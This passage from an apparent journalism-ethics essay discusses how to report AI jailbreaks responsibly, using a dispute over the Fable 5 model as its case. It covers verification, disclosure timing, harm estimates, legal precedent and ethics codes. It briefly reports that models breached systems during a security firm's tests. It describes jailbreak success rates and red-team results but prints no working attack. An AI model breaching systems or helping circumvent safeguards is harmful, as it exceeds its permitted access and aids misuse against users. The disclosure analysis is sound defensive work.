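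Secrecy also makes it easier for an alarming story to be wrong. Someone who read only the officials' version would have believed that Fable 5's safeguards had collapsed. Anthropic's retests and Moussouris's review both contradict that, though neither came from a neutral party. Early readers couldn't be sure which jailbreak had caused the order. SiliconANGLE (2026) first connected the order to a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute had announced on launch day, but also noted a Wall Street Journal report that pointed to Amazon.

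The mistake, if it was one, deprived security teams of a tool that many of them wanted for finding and repairing flaws. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. But according to Moussouris, the colleagues who signed with her had not read Amazon's paper. They could speak about the model's value to defenders and what rival models could do, but they could not tell the public what Amazon had found.

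Nearly everyone involved also had something to gain from a particular version of events. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public and needed the problem to look small, while people who find jailbreaks benefit when it looks large. 0DIN announced in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue had worked on Fable 5 within hours of the model's release. That may be true, but 0DIN sells access to its catalogue, and the count doesn't show whether any of the 11 unlocked something dangerous. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, but officials may still have misunderstood its report.

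Withholding evidence can prevent others from exposing a weak claim. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises Politico's reporting that officials felt they had "proof". They never showed it to the public. The same secrecy allowed Anthropic to leave the exploit code out of its first statement.

These objections are serious when a journalist reports a jailbreak on one party's word, but weaker against jailbreak reporting in general, because journalists can often have a claim checked without publishing the method.

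### How to check a claim without publishing it

#### Independent experts

The simplest approach is to show the evidence to a specialist neither side chose. If the finder or the company insists on choosing, each could name one expert, and the article could report where the two agree. As Moussouris's review illustrates, readers should learn who picked the expert, whether anyone paid them, and whether they ran the test or only read about it. Her post describes reading the paper and does not mention repeating the experiment. An expert who only reads a report carefully can spot a bad argument but may not notice that the results were a fluke.

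#### Controlled access

A larger group can examine the material under agreed conditions, as the approved reviewers of the MLCommons benchmark do. For urgent cases, CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to permanently run the checking process CNAS has proposed, and to authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk.

The government, however, was a party to this dispute. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's supporters would have had some reason to doubt a verdict from either body. A panel that included foreign institutes or university researchers would have been more credible, though slower to arrange. An agency with the power to authorise disclosure also shouldn't be able to forbid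 it, because it could then suppress a finding that embarrassed the government.

#### Success rates and comparisons

Testers can publish results without publishing attacks. Computer Weekly reports that the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours in later ones. Readers can learn from these times that safeguards are improving and that none is perfect, and attackers get very little help from them.

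The most useful figure in the Fable 5 dispute would have been how many more flaws Fable 5 found with the technique than an older model found without it. Suppose testers gave both models the same 50 flawed programs, and Fable 5 found 45 of the flaws. If the older model found 44, the technique added almost nothing, but a score of 12 would support the government's position.

Anthropic's published comparison was less informative. The company said that other models "could" identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit code, but not how many attempts they needed. A model that succeeds in 3% of attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100, so "could" may describe a model that nearly always fails. Some of the flaws were already public, so a model may have learned about them in training. The planted flaws were a better test, and Anthropic could have published separate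 results for them without revealing anything about the technique.

#### A later release date

Details that are dangerous today may be safe to publish after a fix, at least for hosted models. This applies to a system's name as well as to the prompt. In a New York Times story, reprinted by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), British government testers got an AI system to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home. The Times agreed to withhold the system's name for safety reasons, so readers couldn't tell whether it was the chatbot they used, and its maker faced no public pressure to improve it. If the system is hosted, the Times could name it once someone has confirmed that the technique no longer works.

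A finder can also prove now that the evidence exists and release it later. The finder runs the full report through a standard program that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash, and publishes only the hash. When the report comes out, anyone can run the same program and confirm that nobody has changed a word since. The report should include some random text, because otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash. The hash stops a finder from quietly improving the claim after seeing the company's reply, but it doesn't show that the report is correct.

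### What have American courts said?

American courts have seldom had to decide whether someone may publish dangerous instructions. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had relied on public sources and interviews, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was preventing a proper debate. A federal judge blocked the article, partly because he saw no reason the public needed the technical details to have that debate.

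About six months later, another newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine then published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the judge was right, so the decision is a weak precedent. The case also involved nuclear weapons, a subject on which Congress had passed a special secrecy law, and a court would probably need much more persuading to block a story about a chatbot.

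In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. A federal appeals court ruled that the constitutional protection of free speech did not prevent a trial. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended the book to help criminals, and it later settled. The judges indicated that ordinary news reporting would rarely lose free-speech protection in this way, because a news organisation doesn't intend its readers to commit the crime it describes.

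A reporter who printed a prompt to prove a company's claim false would be in a much stronger legal position than someone who sold jailbreaks to fraudsters. Herrera and Nolan also note that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. But no court seems to have ruled on a newspaper that printed a working jailbreak, and publishers outside the United States may have less protection.

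## How should a writer decide what to include and when?

American law lets reporters publish most of what they learn about jailbreaks. But under the ethics code of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ's *Code*, 2024), a legal right to information isn't in itself a reason to publish it. That text dates from 2014. Members approved a revised version in October 2026 with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The revised code is still voluntary and keeps the same four principles (seek the truth, minimise harm, act independently, be accountable), but it also covers potentially harmful content.

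*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) gives researchers comparable advice. It comes from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016. Both documents are too general to settle whether to print a particular prompt, but a writer can combine them with the practice of security researchers into a six-step procedure: confirm the finding, find out where it still works, tell the affected companies, choose a level of detail, set a date, and review the decision after publication.

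### Confirm the finding and find out where it works

A false alarm can damage a company unfairly, and readers can't easily catch the mistake if the story withholds the prompt. Someone other than the person who found the jailbreak should therefore repeat the test with and without it. Models sometimes answer forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so a few alarming answers may be weak evidence that the jailbreak works.

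The number of tries also matters. The invented bank-scam prompt worked in 31 of 50 tries on Tamarisk and 44 of 50 on Osier. If the tries were independent, the true rates are probably between 48% and 74% for Tamarisk and between 76% and 94% for Osier, so the newspaper can fairly say that Osier is weaker. With only ten tries on each, six successes on Tamarisk and nine on Osier would not have been enough to support that claim.

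The tester should also try the prompt on other companies' models to find out which companies to warn. Hosted models change without notice, so the test is worth repeating shortly before publication. If the jailbreak no longer works anywhere, the story is about how long the repair took, and the writer has much less to withhold.

### Tell every affected company on the same day

A company needs the exact prompt to block it, and SPJ tells journalists to give the people they criticise a chance to respond. A reporter can meet both needs with one message that includes the prompt, the model's version and the planned publication date. The reporter shouldn't accept an NDA as a condition of sending it. SPJ also advises journalists to be cautious about making promises and to keep the ones they make, so a reporter who agrees to an embargo should also agree on an end date.

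*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 the security firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but the companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. It wasn't a jailbreak, but if companies disclosed a shared jailbreak without agreeing on a common date, attackers could learn from the first announcement what to try on the other models.

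*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would sort reports by tag. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about one of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports of anything that affects cybersecurity. Until such centres exist, whoever finds a jailbreak has to work out who needs to know.

Sending a warning email takes only a few minutes, so it is worth doing even when the general technique is well known, though a finder then has fair reason not to expect a reward. *ADVERSA* skipped the warning because its general technique was already well known.

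### Weigh each detail separately

For each detail, the writer should compare the story that includes it with the same story without it. The harm from adding a detail is roughly:

Expected harm = readers who would misuse it × share who could not get it elsewhere × chance that it works for them × average harm each of them then does

As an example with invented numbers, if a writer published the exact text of the bank-scam prompt, 400 readers might try to use it for fraud. If a quarter of them could not have found a working jailbreak elsewhere, that leaves 100 people. Those who succeed might do an average of $1,000 of harm, because most steal nothing and a few steal a lot.

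People can try a prompt more than once, so the share of people it works for will be higher than its success rate on a single try. The figures in the table are for people who give up after three tries.

| Where and when | Success rate per try | Readers who succeed within three tries | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamarisk, before its maker blocks the prompt | 62% | 95% | $95,000 |
| Tamarisk, after the block | 6% | 17% | $17,000 |
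| Osier, at any time | 88% | Almost 100% | $100,000 |

Waiting for the block removes about four fifths of the harm on Tamarisk, because the jailbreak is then less likely to work, but waiting achieves nothing on Osier. The article also stays online. If another 400 would-be fraudsters find it over the following years, the expected harm on Osier doubles to $200,000, while the same readers add only $17,000 on Tamarisk with the block in place.

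For Osier, the important input is the share of readers who couldn't get the prompt elsewhere. If a popular website already has it and the share is 1% instead of 25%, the first figure for Osier falls from $100,000 to $4,000. Partnership on AI similarly asks researchers to focus on the capability their own work adds. But the share is hard to estimate, and a writer who wants to publish has a reason to guess low.

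The average harm can outweigh everything else. Suppose a different jailbreak of Tamarisk helps with biological weapons and works equally well, but only four readers would misuse it. If one success in 10,000 led to $10 billion of damage, the average harm would be $1 million and the expected harm $950,000. If the chance were one in a million, the expected harm would be only $9,500. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, so the formula is not much use here. When the worst case is a catastrophe, it is better to judge a detail by its worst realistic harm than by its average harm, as Maple and colleagues did.

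A severity rating, such as one on the Frontier Model Forum scale that Ferreira reported, can help a writer estimate how much harm a jailbreak could do, but it doesn't measure how many of a newspaper's readers would misuse the prompt.

#### What does the detail add?

The benefits are harder to put in dollars. Suppose ten fraudsters a week already use the trick on Tamarisk, each doing $1,000 of harm, and the story gets Tamarisk's maker to act two weeks sooner, preventing $20,000 of harm. A story that gave the success rates but left out the prompt would probably put nearly as much pressure on the company, so most of that $20,000 isn't a benefit of printing the prompt.

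It is more practical to ask who needs the detail, what they would do with it, and whether they could get it privately. Tamarisk's engineers and an outside expert can both get the prompt privately, so a newspaper that can't think of anyone else who needs it should not publish it.

Results for named models often pass this test. In July, FAR.AI, Gleave's nonprofit, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) after testing how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Customers can use these results to compare the models, and the two companies whose safeguards broke are under pressure to explain why. Attackers also learn which models to try first, but they don't get a working prompt.

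*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) was more cautious. It published cleaned-up prompts and scoring rules, but only peer reviewers and the affected companies can get the full transcripts and the list matching models to companies. This protects the weaker models but leaves the public with little basis for choosing between companies.

People who would use a detail can sometimes make a good case for publishing it. Child-safety experts told Maple and colleagues that separate results for each model would help organisations that deal with child sexual exploitation. The benchmark's team now expects to publish those results once it can give margins of error.

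### Set dates, then check again

A writer can publish different parts of a story at different times. An article that gives only the scope of a jailbreak could run once the companies have had a fair chance to reply, perhaps within a week. A description of the method should wait until someone independent has confirmed that every affected hosted model blocks the jailbreak, and even then should appear only if it adds something useful.

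The first message to a company should include a deadline, because otherwise the company can keep asking for more time. Anthropic blocked the Fable 5 technique in under three weeks, so 30 days seems reasonable for a hosted model, and Transluce's 60 days would be a generous limit. For an open-weight model, a short delay gives businesses that run it time to add their own classifier, but the prompt remains unsafe to print however long the writer waits.

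After publication, the reporter should test the jailbreak again and tell readers whether it is still blocked. The reporter should also check whether anyone has posted the prompt in the article's comments. If the story withheld something "until the company fixes it", the newspaper should reconsider that decision after the fix. Partnership on AI warns that a one-off review can create a false sense of security, and SPJ asks journalists to update a story throughout its life.

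### Details that are easy to miss

A reporter can follow all these steps and still give the method away in an image or video. A cropped screenshot may show enough of a prompt to reveal how it works, and viewers can pause a video that shows the whole prompt for half a second. The image description written for blind readers can also include the prompt. Retyping the harmless part of the chatbot's answer is safer.

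Links cause a similar problem. Naming a website full of working prompts, as Fortune's 2023 story did, undoes much of the care taken in the rest of an article.

Blacking out the important words in a jailbreak prompt may no longer work, because a reader can ask an AI model to suggest what is missing. Before publication, a colleague who hasn't seen the original could try to rebuild the prompt from the draft with a model's help. If the colleague succeeds, the draft reveals the method and needs another edit. If the colleague fails, that is only mildly reassuring, since some readers will be more skilled and patient.

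A headline such as "Anyone can break this chatbot in seconds" may persuade more people to try, and it may not be accurate. SPJ asks journalists to take particular care not to oversimplify when promoting a story. "Chatbot wrote bank scams in tests" describes the failure without advertising how easy it was to cause. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so they may need to explain the risk to the editor who does.

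It is harder to decide how to cover the person who found the jailbreak. An admiring profile of someone who posts working jailbreaks may encourage others to do the same. But public credit is often the only reward for a person who reports a flaw privately, and readers need to know who the source is to judge the source's motives. A story can name the finder without glorifying them, mention anything they sell, and say whether they told the companies before going public.

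### Hard cases

#### The company does not answer

People who want to publish the prompt can argue that they have no other way to get the attention of a company that ignores a private warning. If ignoring warnings always kept the details secret, companies would learn to ignore them. Opponents can argue that fraud victims would suffer for the company's bad behaviour. Publishing the prompt might not even speed up the repair, judging by Kenna Security's study of software exploits.

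If the company doesn't reply to a report of a jailbreak, the reporter should try a second contact and CERT/CC, then publish on the planned date without the method. The story should say when the company received the report and that it didn't reply. An independent expert's confirmation makes it harder for the company to dismiss the problem later.

#### The prompt has already gone viral

Withholding a prompt that millions of people have seen can look pointless. Tom Rosenstiel, who advised SPJ on its new code, says in CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) that the press is now less a gatekeeper than "an annotator over what people have heard elsewhere". On this view, a newspaper should openly discuss the prompt and explain what it does.

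But a prompt can be famous on one forum and unknown to most newspaper readers. Even if only 1% of would-be fraudsters couldn't find it elsewhere, a large newspaper may reach many of them. Rosenstiel's description also allows a reporter to leave out the prompt's text. Readers who have heard about the jailbreak mainly need to know whether it still works, which models it affects and whether its answers are dangerous, and a reporter can tell them this without reprinting the prompt.

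#### The flaw is in an open-weight model

Delay seems to protect nobody, since there is no fix to wait for. The businesses that run Osier could also use the prompt to test whether their own classifiers stop it. This makes the case for publication stronger than it is for most hosted models. But the printed prompt would also help fraudsters indefinitely.

A public warning with private access to the prompt meets most of the businesses' needs. But if thousands of businesses run Osier, someone will probably leak the prompt. It would be safer for Osier's maker to release a classifier that recognises the jailbreak, so that businesses can protect themselves without receiving the prompt.

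#### Nobody else can check the claim

Reporters sometimes can't verify a jailbreak because the model is offline or the finder won't show anyone the evidence. They may still want to publish, because the claim would be very important if true and because waiting for proof lets whoever controls the evidence block the story. However, publishing unverified claims also benefits people who invent or exaggerate jailbreaks.

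If the only evidence for a jailbreak is the word of the person who claims to have found it, the story should usually wait. The exception is a claim that has already had consequences, as when the US government forced Fable 5 offline. The public then needs to know about the decision even if the reason for it is uncertain, and the story should explain what evidence would confirm or refute the claim.

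If a reporter has the prompt and the company denies that it works, the reporter can ask whether the company objects to publication. A company that believes its denial has less reason to object, and one that objects should be willing to let an independent expert test the prompt. The company's consent isn't enough to justify publishing the prompt, because it may work on another developer's model.

### Where the two codes conflict

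Partnership on AI and SPJ both want writers to weigh public benefit against harm, and both allow them to withhold information. Partnership on AI says researchers who study attacks should be able to warn others without giving malicious users the means to carry them out, for example by redacting parts of a paper, releasing it in stages or giving code only to vetted people. SPJ tells journalists to provide source material "when it is relevant and appropriate", and a working jailbreak prompt will often be inappropriate.

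Partnership on AI and SPJ differ most over material that is already public. Partnership on AI expects less discussion of the consequences when a paper adds little to earlier work, though it acknowledges that a small advance can have large effects. SPJ tells journalists to avoid pandering to lurid curiosity "even if others do", so a prompt's popularity is a weak excuse for printing it. SPJ's rule is better for a newspaper, whose readers gain almost nothing from another copy of the prompt. A researcher who needs to show exactly what was tested has more reason to follow Partnership on AI.

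The two also disagree about who should decide. Partnership on AI wants a separate group of experts to review risky papers, partly because ordinary peer reviewers have different skills. SPJ wants journalists to resist outside pressure on their coverage. An editor can follow both by asking specialists for advice but keeping the final decision, which is especially important if the specialists work for AI companies. Partnership on AI admits that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or to protect its property.

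Partnership on AI asks researchers to discuss how people could misuse their work, and SPJ asks journalists to explain their ethical choices, but a very thorough explanation could tell attackers what to try. Partnership on AI suggests giving reviewers the full discussion and redacting parts of it before publication. A newspaper can similarly record its full reasons internally and tell readers only that it withheld the prompt because the flaw hasn't been fixed.

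SPJ could also issue separate guidance on jailbreaks. In 2014, its draft code included a line urging caution about reporting some suicides. According to Poynter (2014), the committee removed the line shortly before the vote and planned to write fuller guidance instead. SPJ could update separate guidance on jailbreaks as models change, whereas it has revised its code only six times in a hundred years.
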